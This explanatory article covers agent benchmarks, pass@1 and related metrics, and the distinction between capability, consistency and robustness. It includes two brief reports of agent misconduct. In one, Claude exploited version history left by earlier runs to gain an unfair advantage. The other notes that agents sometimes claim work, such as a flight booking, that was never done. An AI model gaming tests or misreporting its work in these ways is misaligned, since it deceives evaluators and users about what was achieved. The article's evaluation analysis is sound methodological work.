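# What single-attempt success rates hide about AI agents: capability, robustness and the evidence in trajectories

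## How an agent is run and scored on a benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools may be a command line, a web browser, a database or an office application. A tester can compare a chatbot's reply with a reference answer. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, such as by writing files, editing code or booking flights, so testing it requires an environment in which it can act. Researchers have built dozens of benchmarks that provide one. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) reviews benchmarks for web browsing, software engineering, scientific work and customer service, among others.

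A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The usual headline result is pass@1 ("pass at one"), roughly the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, turns that text into actions. It supplies the tools, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and controls how much of the history the model receives at each step. It also limits the number of steps and tokens, the word fragments that models take in and produce.

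An agent is the model and the harness together, and a score belongs to the pair. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers published in January 2026, is explicit about this. So are Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark in which agents try to outperform published research code: they name each agent by its model but warn that the harness is part of what they measure. The same model in another harness is another agent and may get another score. (Anthropic also speaks of an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that starts the attempts, stores the records and adds up the marks. The word "harness" alone normally means the agent's own.)

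A task has three essential parts: an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is the procedure that marks a finished attempt as pass or fail. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) writes them as a triple (I, E, G). Many benchmarks add a worked solution, meant to prove that the task can be done and that the grader accepts a correct result. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists this solution as the fourth component of every task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of 89 command-line tasks.

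### One run from start to finish

In an invented example, a retailer keeps its orders in a database. The instruction asks for total second-quarter sales per region, minus refunds, to be saved in /reports/q2_sales.csv. The environment is a container, a sealed-off miniature computer, with the database, an empty /reports folder and the ordinary command-line programs. The grader is a short script that compares the four regional totals in the file with the correct ones. The attempt passes if all four match to the cent and fails otherwise, including when the file is missing.

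A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. This run begins in a fresh copy of the container, where the harness gives the model the instruction and one tool, a shell that executes commands. The model's first call lists the tables in the database: orders, refunds and regions. Its second prints their columns. The amounts are whole numbers that could be dollars or cents, so the model prints a few orders, which show that they are cents. It then writes a query that adds up the orders by region and subtracts the refunds. The database returns an error because two tables have a column with the same name and the query does not specify which one to use. The model corrects the query and gets four totals. It divides them by 100, writes the file, prints the file to check it, and reports that the summary is in place. The grader starts only after this final message. It opens the file, confirms that the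 totals are right and returns a pass.

Each run starts in a fresh container because anything left over from one run can affect the next. Anthropic reports internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by earlier runs.

The ordered record of everything between the instruction and the closing message is the trajectory, also known as the transcript or trace. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define it for a run of K steps as

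τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening context with the instruction, G is what the model generates at a step (reasoning, text, tool calls), R is what the environment returns, and ⊕ means that one piece follows the other. The environment's replies belong in the record because the model's next step depends on them as much as on its own earlier words. In the sales run, the database error is one of the R's and the corrected query is part of the G after it.

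The grader in the example does not use this record, and real graders often don't either. Terminal-Bench scores the final state of the container. According to *MetaPI* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, the tests are added to the container only after the agent has finished, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. When a script cannot judge the result, a second language model may do so. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work from investment banking, consulting and law, gives its judge model the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one criterion at a time, but not the trajectory. The process affects the grade only when a run exceeds 250 steps, which counts as a failure.

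Checking the end state lets agents complete a task in different ways. Anthropic advises against graders that require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers did not foresee. In the sales task, an agent that adds up the orders in a Python script does just as well as one that writes a database query. Checking the end state also keeps agents from getting credit for work they only claim to have done. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, and in the sales task a closing message that reports success earns no credit if /reports is empty.

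### What pass@1 measures

A second run of the same agent on the sales task may go differently. Models usually pick each token with an element of chance, and tools can respond differently or at different speeds. So the agent has a probability of success on each task, and the exact definition of pass@1 starts from there. Let p_i be the probability that one run of the agent on task i ends in a pass. For a benchmark of N tasks,

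pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that p_i is a definite number only if the model, harness, environment and grader stay fixed. Chance then affects the result of each run but not p_i itself. They also point out that p_i measures a task's difficulty for one agent, so a different agent has a different p_i on the same task.

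An evaluator can't observe p_i directly, so they estimate it by running task i m times, counting the passes c_i, and computing c_i/m. The mean of these estimates over all tasks is the estimate of pass@1. Vidgen and colleagues run each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks. Mang and colleagues, like most evaluators, run each agent once per task, so every c_i/m is either 0 or 1 and the estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely report the number of runs. A published "pass@1 of 60%" could therefore be based on several runs per task or only one. An estimate from one run per task is noisier but still right on average.

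The mean also depends on which tasks it includes. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds on one task with probability 0.2 and on another with probability 0.8. If an evaluator draws the hard task three times out of four, the agent's chance of success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the mix is reversed, it is 0.65. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above gives the former. More runs can make that estimate as precise as desired, but they cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

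The single-attempt success rate became standard partly because agent benchmarks adopted the procedure from work on code generation, which Bjarnason and colleagues date to 2019 and 2021. Another reason is the time that repeated runs take. A run in FrontierCS 2 may last five hours, so running 12 agents once on each of 48 tasks can take up to 2,880 hours of agent time, and eight runs each would take eight times as long.

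The figure is also easy to interpret. Vidgen and colleagues justify their choice of pass@1 by explaining that it gives the probability that an agent passes a randomly chosen benchmark task when run once. That is close to what a user cares about, since, as Milletarì and Kundu observe, people want an agent to solve the task without being asked again. Pass@1 also makes agents easy to compare, provided that they face the same tasks and the same grader. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, both require choosing a value for k first. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), calls task completion a predominant and essential measure of agents, while noting the complaint that it gives little detailed insight into failures.

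### What the figure leaves out

Pass@1 is an agent's average score over runs on one fixed version of each task, with each run scored on its end result. Averaging hides how much results vary between runs of the same task. Using one version of each task leaves open whether the agent would still succeed if the task changed, and scoring the end result leaves out what the agent did during the run.

A pass@1 score doesn't show whether an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose the sales agent attempts a task ten times and gets the totals right in seven attempts, but mistakes cents for dollars in the other three. Its p for this task is then around 0.7, and it would get a pass@1 of about 70% on a benchmark of ten such tasks. An agent that always passes seven of the ten tasks and always fails the other three would also get 70%. Anthropic's explanation that a pass@1 of 50% means success at half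 the tasks on the first try fits both kinds of agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers to draft federal guidance on benchmarks, points out that people can identify the failing tasks and take precautions if those tasks are fixed, but not if the failures change from run to run. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases only if the evaluator reports results task by task, because averaging them into pass@1 just makes the average more precise.

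A slightly changed version of the task keeps the same instruction, database and grader but makes /reports read-only. The correct totals and the work of finding them are also the same. An agent that tries to save the file gets an error, but it can still pass if it works out the cause, restores write access and saves again. Singh and colleagues give a similar example, in which the working directory becomes read-only. We cannot infer the p for this version from the p for the original task. If one agent passes both versions and another passes only the original, a benchmark that contains only the original would give them the same score. Mohammadi and colleagues list robustness (stable performance when the input or the environment changes) as a separate objective from consistency over repetitions of the identical task.

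The score also omits how the run went. Suppose that after the database error the model sends the same faulty query eleven more times, tidies an unrelated folder, finds an old spreadsheet of the same orders and adds that up instead. If the totals happen to match, the grader returns a pass, as it did for the orderly run. Very different runs can also receive the same fail. One run might compute all four totals correctly but save them under the wrong file name, while another never manages to open the database. The score alone does not show whether the agent lacked the capability, meaning the knowledge and skill that suffice for the task under favourable conditions, or had it and made a mistake at the last step. Partial credit helps in some cases. Vidgen and colleagues also publish the average share of criteria that each agent's output meets, which distinguishes nearly complete work from work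 that meets few or none. But a sales grader that awarded a quarter of a point for each correct total in q2_sales.csv would still give the misnamed file zero.

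## What it means to be capable of a task and still fail it

Most people would say that the agent that saved four correct totals under the wrong file name can do the sales task, and that the agent that has never been seen to open the database can't. Researchers routinely make such judgements without an agreed vocabulary for them. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that capability testing is fast becoming its own field, although nobody has properly examined what it means for a model to have a capability.

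### Capability, consistency, robustness and strategy

An agent is capable of a task if it has the knowledge and skills to complete it when the tools work, the instruction is clear, and the limits on steps and tokens are generous. An agent that can match refunds to regions, write the query and save the result is capable of the sales task, even if its next run fails.

Consistency means getting the same result each time the agent repeats the same task. An agent that mistakes cents for dollars in three runs out of ten is inconsistent. An agent that fails all ten runs is perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only if the agent also succeeds.

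Execution robustness means continuing to succeed when conditions change but the goal and the core knowledge required stay the same. Suppose the database starts returning the same columns in a different order. An agent that reads the column names gets the same totals as before, but one that always takes the third column to be the amount gets nonsense in every run. The second agent is consistent and can still subtract refunds from sales, but it isn't robust.

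A strategy is the course of action an agent follows in a run, together with the assumptions it makes about the environment. In the sales task, an agent might query the tables, convert cents to dollars and write the file, assuming that every amount is in cents and that the folder accepts new files. The instruction mentions neither assumption. Singh and colleagues write A(τ, E) for the set of assumptions that must hold for trajectory τ to succeed in environment E. This set depends on the trajectory as well as the task. An agent that adds up the orders in a Python script needs Python to be available, but one that writes a database query does not.

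A strategy breakdown is a point where the agent's strategy stops advancing the task and the agent repeats itself, drifts or gives up instead of revising the strategy. For example, an agent's save command fails because the folder is read-only, and the agent sends the same command six more times and then ends the run. An error message alone is not a breakdown, because the agent may read it and change course. A run can also fail without a breakdown. An agent that mistakes cents for dollars can finish every step without getting stuck and deliver totals a hundred times too large. A run with a breakdown can still pass if the agent happens to find another way to the right result.

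Breakdowns are hard to count automatically. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of criteria and measures, lists a "loop rate", which is one minus the ratio of distinct actions or states to total steps in a run. The agent that kept repeating the save command gets a high loop rate, but so does an agent that sensibly checks every minute whether a slow job has finished. An agent that takes many useless actions without repeating any gets a loop rate of zero.

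Other papers define these terms differently, especially "reliability". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (whether the damage stays limited when it does). Its definition of consistency is also broader than the one above, because it includes whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of resources from run to run. Lassiter and Bent use "reliability" for steady performance over time and across repetitions, and contrast it with robustness.

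Rabanser and colleagues say that all four of their dimensions are independent of raw capability. They calculate robustness scores, for example, by dividing accuracy under a disturbance, such as reordered data fields, by accuracy without it and capping the result at 1. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks both with and without the disturbance therefore gets a perfect score.

The meaning of "capability" also varies. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. By this definition, an agent that solves a task only occasionally does not have the capability. There is a good reason to require stability, since a single failure may come from an unlucky generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer, so one failure is not enough for a diagnosis. However, the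 definition leaves no term for an agent that can do a task but often fails it.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability from reliability using a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine on every attempt and the tenth on none. If it later solves six on every attempt and four on none, it has lost capability but is as reliable as before on the six it still solves. If instead it still solves nine, but each only on some attempts, it has kept its capability and lost its reliability. The share of tasks it solves at least once stays at 90%, while the share it solves every time falls from 90% to zero.

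### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) gave the standard form of the idea that someone can know how to do a thing and still fail at it. It separates competence, the internal knowledge behind an ability, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, from performance, which is what the person observably does. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) note in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that competence and good performance can each occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or knows the material but fails from nerves.

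Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers had neglected the distinction between performance and competence when comparing people with machines. When an image classifier makes a mistake that no person would make, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or a superficial constraint may keep it from showing knowledge it has. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons to distinguish these cases. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, such comparisons involve limiting machines as humans are limited, limiting humans as machines are, and adapting the tasks to whichever species performs them.

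Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which a fairer comparison between people and language models changed the result. One group of researchers had found that people were better at matching subject and verb across deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

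Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that machines have knowledge in the human sense. Their definition is similar to the definition of capability above. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure on a test of some competence always shows that the competence is missing. Three kinds of interference can make a system fail even though it has the competence. First, the test may demand something beyond the competence it is meant to measure. For example, some models do worse when a prompt asks which of two sentences is grammatical than when a researcher compares the probabilities they assign to the two sentences. Second, the model may have too little computation to work with, and then solve the same problem when allowed to write out a longer chain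 of reasoning. Third, one process inside the network can disrupt another. Small networks that have learned a general method for modular addition can still make mistakes because memorised answers interfere with it.

An agent can also fail because of its harness, which might trim the history and drop the list of column names before the model writes its query. This is outside interference to someone who wants to know what the model can do, but a defect of the agent to someone who wants to buy it.

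### The case for taking failures at face value

There is a serious argument on the other side. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call it the Robustness Strategy and introduce it with a tutor whose student does well at arithmetic. The tutor then learns that the student performs at the level of chance on other instructors' tests. It is hard to square this with a real understanding of arithmetic, and the tutor begins to wonder whether the student cheated or had memorised questions that the tutor kept reusing. For a language model the argument runs:

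1. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly across every type of task for which that capability suffices.
2. The model fails some task of this type.
3. So we should lower our credence that it has the capability, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the argument as a reason to deny that language models have minds, but it carries over directly to agents. They accept it in principle but object to how people apply it. The conclusion follows only if no other explanation of the failure is at least as good. For instance, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks of several letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

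People also fail in predictable ways at tasks they can generally do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on "my son". They gave the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was the parent who died. An agent may be making much the same mistake when it carries out a familiar routine in an environment where one detail has changed.

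The more likely a capable agent was to fail anyway, the less a failure should lower an evaluator's confidence that the agent has the capability. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that an agent has a capability, that a capable agent would fail 30% of the time because it performs inconsistently, and that an agent without the capability would always fail. One failure lowers the odds from 9 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence. Three independent failures lower it to about 20%. If the step limit was so tight that a capable agent would also have failed, the failures should not change the evaluator's confidence. The Robustness Strategy therefore provides weak evidence against capability when an agent has one odd failure, and strong evidence when it fails repeatedly with no obvious obstacle.

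The premise about tasks for which the capability "suffices" causes the most trouble, because the verdict depends on how finely one describes the capability. Grzankowski and colleagues raise this as the Specificity Problem. Knowing how to total sales suffices for the sales task with an ordinary folder. If the folder is read-only, the agent must also know something about file permissions, so a failure may not be evidence that it can't total sales.

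### Four signs of capability and how each misleads

Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they rely on signs of it, such as success in at least one of several runs. But an agent can also succeed by chance. If the sales task asked only which of four regions had sold the most, an agent that guessed at random would be right a quarter of the time and would have a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The actual task asks for four totals to the cent, which would be very hard to guess, so one success is much stronger evidence of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how training changes the reasoning of language models, guards against lucky guesses by requiring a success probability above a set margin. It treats a probability below about 0.023 as practically zero, because that is roughly the highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence,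 with no success in 128 attempts.

An agent that succeeds on the unaltered version of a task may have memorised the answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that outsiders often cannot find out whether a test item was in a model's training data, because developers keep the data private. A model that has not seen the exact item may still piece an answer together from similar ones. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* cites Subbarao Kambhampati's term for this, "approximate retrieval". An evaluator can rule out a memorised answer by putting new amounts into the sales database, so that remembered totals would be wrong. The agent may still have memorised a series of commands that works as long as the environment looks the way it did in training. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that it is unclear how different a task must be before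 success on it shows real generalisation.

Evaluators can also tell the agent about an obstacle and see whether it then succeeds. If an agent fails with a read-only folder but passes once the instruction mentions that the folder is read-only, it evidently knew how to restore write access. But the hint shortens the task, because the agent no longer has to run into the problem, work out its cause and give up a plan that assumed otherwise. Singh and colleagues found that such disclosure recovers most of the success lost to changed environments, but they say it does not measure adaptation. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes a model's "natural capability", its success rate on a step without help, from its "intrinsic capability", its success rate when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps on which that step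 depends. A high intrinsic capability shows that the model can do the step, but not whether it would have reached that step alone. Failure after a hint is more informative, because an agent that knows the folder is read-only and still can't save a file there probably doesn't know how to restore write access.

A fourth method is to ask the model questions about the task instead of having it do the task, but a model that answers correctly may still fail to apply what it knows. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but did far worse when they had to use a concept they had just defined, by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing them. Similarly, a model may correctly explain that refunds must be subtracted from each region's sales and then write a query that subtracts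 some of them twice. Questions can also underestimate what an agent can do, since an agent that cannot recall the option a command needs may look it up in the manual during the run and complete the task.

These errors have different causes, so the signs are stronger evidence together than separately. For example, an agent that repeatedly produces exact totals from new data has neither guessed nor recited an answer.

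### Attempts and rounds

Success in at least one of k attempts is also a limited measure of capability because it depends on how long each attempt may last. The orderly run of the sales task took seven tool calls. An agent that works this way would fail even a thousand attempts if each were limited to four calls, but it would be wrong to conclude that it lacks the skill.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure success with two budgets. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. To estimate it for one problem, they run the agent n times with the limit T, count the successes c_T, and compute

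PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the n would all be failures.

Raising k with T fixed shows whether the agent ever succeeds within that many rounds, and how much it owes to repeated tries. Raising T with k fixed shows what it gains from going deeper into the environment. The example Zhai and colleagues give is a "bridge question": what is the nationality of the director of a certain film? The agent must search for the film, read the director's name and search for that person. With one search per attempt it cannot do both, however often it starts again, because the second search depends on the result of the first. If one more round adds much more than twice as many attempts would, a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on longer runs. (The example isn't quite watertight.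 With enough attempts an agent could guess a common nationality and be right, so the budget of attempts lets in luck here as well.)

Zhai and colleagues built the measure to find out what reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, does for agents. A rise in pass@1 from 30% to 60% could mean that the agent has learned to solve new problems, which they call capability expansion, or that it solves the old ones more steadily, which they call efficiency improvement. They ran each version of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 64 times per problem. On 100 bridge questions with up to five searches, the original model solved 77 at least once. The reinforcement-trained version solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. A version trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems solved only 73 at least once.

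They conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged what the agent can do, but the numbers behind this are small. On 100 mathematics problems that were not used in training and were attempted without a search tool, the trained version gained three problems and lost three, so a few problems evidently switch between solved and unsolved by chance. The evidence looks stronger with their other set of search questions included, which again showed five gained and one lost. But a problem with no success in 64 runs could still have a true success rate of nearly 0.05, by the same reasoning that gives 0.023 for 128 runs. The original model may therefore have been able to solve some of the "new" problems already.

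Zhai and colleagues put a problem inside an agent's capability boundary if the agent's probability of success is above zero with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this would include nearly every problem, because ordinary random sampling gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability. In practice, the boundary depends on the number of runs. Testing an agent with either budget doesn't measure execution robustness, because the environment stays the same throughout.

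### Three hard cases

An agent that passes a task once in a hundred runs has a negligible chance of success by the standard of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, while for Zhai and colleagues a single success is enough to show capability. The pass rate alone can't settle the question, because two agents can have nearly the same rate for different reasons. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each right with a probability of 0.8, it will pass about 1.2% of the time even though it has every skill the task needs. Another agent may have no idea how to do one particular step and get it right by accident in one run out of a hundred. In the failed runs, the first agent's errors are scattered over all 20 steps, while the second agent's runs almost all end at the same one. It is reasonable to call the first agent capable but very inconsistent and to say that the second lacks the capability,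 though neither should be given the task unsupervised.

A different problem arises when an agent knows the method but never checks its output. It computes the sales totals, forgets to divide by 100, writes the file and reports success. Comparing the file with a few of the orders would have exposed the mistake. To test whether the agent lacks a skill or only fails to use it, an evaluator can have the harness require a check before the run ends. If the agent then finds and corrects the error, it had the skill but failed to use it. If it sees totals in the hundreds of millions for a small shop and judges them plausible, it lacks a piece of knowledge, and reminding it to check will not help.

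The agent that cannot cope with a read-only folder does everything right until the save command fails. It is capable of the original task. In the altered version, it may not know how to change permissions, it may know but misread the error message, or it may read the message correctly and still repeat the command. Asking it directly about permissions, or giving it a hint about the folder, can help distinguish these cases, with the reservations above. The failure clearly shows poor execution robustness only if the agent has the knowledge and doesn't use it.

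### Is adapting a capability too?

Noticing a change and adjusting to it can itself be counted as a capability. Singh and colleagues call adaptation a capability throughout. Lassiter and Bent report a hierarchy of agentic capabilities in which adaptability, meaning that the agent recognises a failing approach and changes it, is the third of five levels. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* uses the term "resilience capability" for success when the earlier results a model receives are false. On this view, an agent that fails with a read-only folder lacks a capability. Whether that is the right conclusion depends on how the evaluator describes the task, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. The folder is a side issue if the task is "work out the totals and save them", but coping with it is central if the task is "get this report delivered whatever state the computer is in".

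Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence under study. Whether a demand meets the second condition depends on how one defines the competence. They discuss a dispute over this point. Language models had done well at letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool. That answer won't convince someone who thinks such counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

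The distinction between capability and robustness is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on ordinary command-line tasks. Its pass@1 rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unaltered test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on versions with a changed environment. They then trained the same model on an equally large set in which half the tasks had altered environments. It scored about the same on the unaltered tasks (56.2%) but reached 27.6% on the altered ones. Training on ordinary tasks had made the model more competent but left it nearly as brittle, while training under changed conditions made it more robust. That improvement could also be called a new capability, but a developer who looked only at the pass rate on unaltered tasks would still have chosen the wrong training data.

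The right repair depends on why the agent fails. If it doesn't know how refunds work, running it five times and choosing the best result wastes money, but a better model or a page of documentation may solve the problem. If it gets the totals right in seven runs out of ten, running it several times and comparing the results may be enough. If it knows the method but fails because of a problem with a folder, the developer can fix the folder, have the harness flag repeated errors, or train the model in environments that contain faults.

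## Why one attempt per task cannot separate steady agents from erratic ones

An evaluator who runs an agent several times on each task can report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. If the agent passes task i with probability p_i and its runs are independent, averaging over the tasks gives

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

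pass^k = average of p_i^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1 when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a result from tau-bench that shows how far the figures can drift apart. GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but it passed all eight of eight attempts on only 25%. (They print the 25% as pass@8. That must be a slip, since an agent can't succeed at least once in eight attempts less often than it succeeds in one. Their remark that the chance of at least one failure in eight runs approaches 75% fits pass^8.)

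For c_i successes in m runs of each task, with m at least as large as k, Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard estimates:

pass@k ≈ average of 1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ average of C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)

Zhai and colleagues adapted the pass@k formula to limits on the number of rounds. The fraction in the pass^k formula is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes.

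The sales agent got the totals right in seven of its ten runs. There are 252 possible groups of five runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so its estimated pass^5 on this task is 8.3%. Its estimated pass@5 is 100%, because with only three failures, every group of five includes a success. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the formula above gives the right pass^5 on average. Raising the success rate to the fifth power, which gives 16.8% here, is too high on average, because a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

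### What single attempts leave open

Suppose an evaluator draws tasks at random from a large pool and runs an agent once on each. If p_i is the agent's chance of passing task i, then each draw ends in a pass with probability equal to the mean of p_i over the pool. The results therefore behave like tosses of a coin with that mean as its bias. Two agents with the same mean produce every sequence of passes and fails with the same probability, even if one always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has the same chance of passing every task. No statistic computed from single attempts can tell these agents apart, and adding more tasks doesn't help.

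The variance shows what is missing. A result that is either 0 or 1 and has the mean μ must have the variance μ(1 − μ), which splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The variance of p_i, the agent's probability of succeeding on task i, measures how much success rates differ between tasks. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) measures how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task, which is how erratic the agent is. One attempt per task is enough to estimate the sum of these two quantities, but not either one separately.

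Two runs per task are enough to divide it. The share of tasks that the agent passes twice estimates the average of p_i², and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of p_i. With k runs per task, the probability of j successes is the average of C(k, j) p_i^j (1 − p_i)^(k − j). Multiplied out, this contains no power of p_i higher than k, so the counts of successes depend only on the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to p_i^k. These averages are the first k moments of the distribution of p_i, and they equal pass^1 through pass^k. They don't determine the rest of the distribution, including the share of tasks on which p_i is exactly zero.

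(A published benchmark is a fixed list and not a random draw, and an evaluator may know from other agents that certain tasks are hard. That is outside knowledge, though. It isn't in the agent's own column of passes and fails.)

For k above 1, raising pass@1 to the power k underestimates pass^k whenever an agent's success probability varies across tasks. An agent with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 on two tasks has a pass@1 of 0.5, and 0.5² is 0.25. Its pass^2 is the average of 0.04 and 0.64, which is 0.34. The gap arises because the curve x^k bends upwards, so the average of the powers can't fall below the power of the average. By the same reasoning, pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

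In the tau-bench example, if GPT-4o had an independent 61% chance of passing each run of every task, it would be expected to pass all eight runs on 1.9% of the tasks. It did so on 25%, so its successes must have clustered on tasks that it nearly always passed.

### Three agents with the same score

Three hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each has a pass@1 of 60%. Agent A always solves six tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.6. Agent C always solves four tasks, solves another four half the time and never solves the remaining two.

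| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| B | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% | 0.04 |
| C | 60% | 78.8% | 41.3% | 0.6 |

The last column is the average of (2p_i − 1)². It is 1 for an agent that always gets the same result on a given task and 0 for an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance between runs of a task, the score falls as that variance rises. The score is also twice the chance that two runs of a task agree, minus 1. For agent B, that chance, p² + (1 − p)², is 0.52, so the score is 0.04.

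Like any measure of consistency, the score means little without pass@1 beside it. Using c_i/m in place of p_i overstates the score when m is small. Every agent looks perfectly consistent with one run per task, and agent B would still score 0.36 on average with three. Counting how often pairs of runs agree avoids this bias.

Running each of the ten tasks twice usually distinguishes the erratic agents from the steady one. A's two results always agree, while the chance that B's agree on all ten tasks is about 1 in 700. C is harder to distinguish from A because only four of its tasks vary, and its paired results all agree one time in sixteen.

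### The gap as "latent competence"

In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the gap between pass@k and pass^k as "latent competence", ability that a model can't apply reliably. They used CAR-bench, where an in-car assistant has 58 tools and must obey 19 policies. GPT-5.5 solved 87.7% of the tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) and 59.9% in all three (pass^3), a gap of 27.8 points.

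The size of the gap depends on k. For the same model on the same tasks, it was 15.6 points at k = 2. The gap is zero at k = 1, and as k grows it approaches the share of tasks with p_i strictly between 0 and 1, including those with p_i very close to 0 or 1. That limit is 0% for agent A, 100% for B and 40% for C. Gaps from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same k.

The gap for a single task, 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k, is also the same for a pass probability of p as for 1 − p. At k = 3, a task that the agent passes nine times in ten adds 0.27 to the gap, and so does a task that it passes one time in ten. The gap can reasonably be called latent competence in the nine-in-ten case, but in the one-in-ten case it might reflect luck, as with the agent that guesses which region sold the most.

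Wu and colleagues also offer some evidence that the agent already had the ability. They had a language model compare successful and failed runs and write short rules for tool use and behaviour, which the agent then consulted at each turn. Pass^3 for GPT-5.5 rose to 94.5% with no change to the underlying model. But they developed the rules on the same tasks that they report, and 94.5% is higher than the original pass@3, so at least 6.8 points of the final figure can't have been latent ability by their own measure. The method still produced a considerable gain on a hidden set of tasks, which is a better test. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached a pass^3 of 70% there, a relative increase of 40% over the baseline.

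### What repeated runs have found

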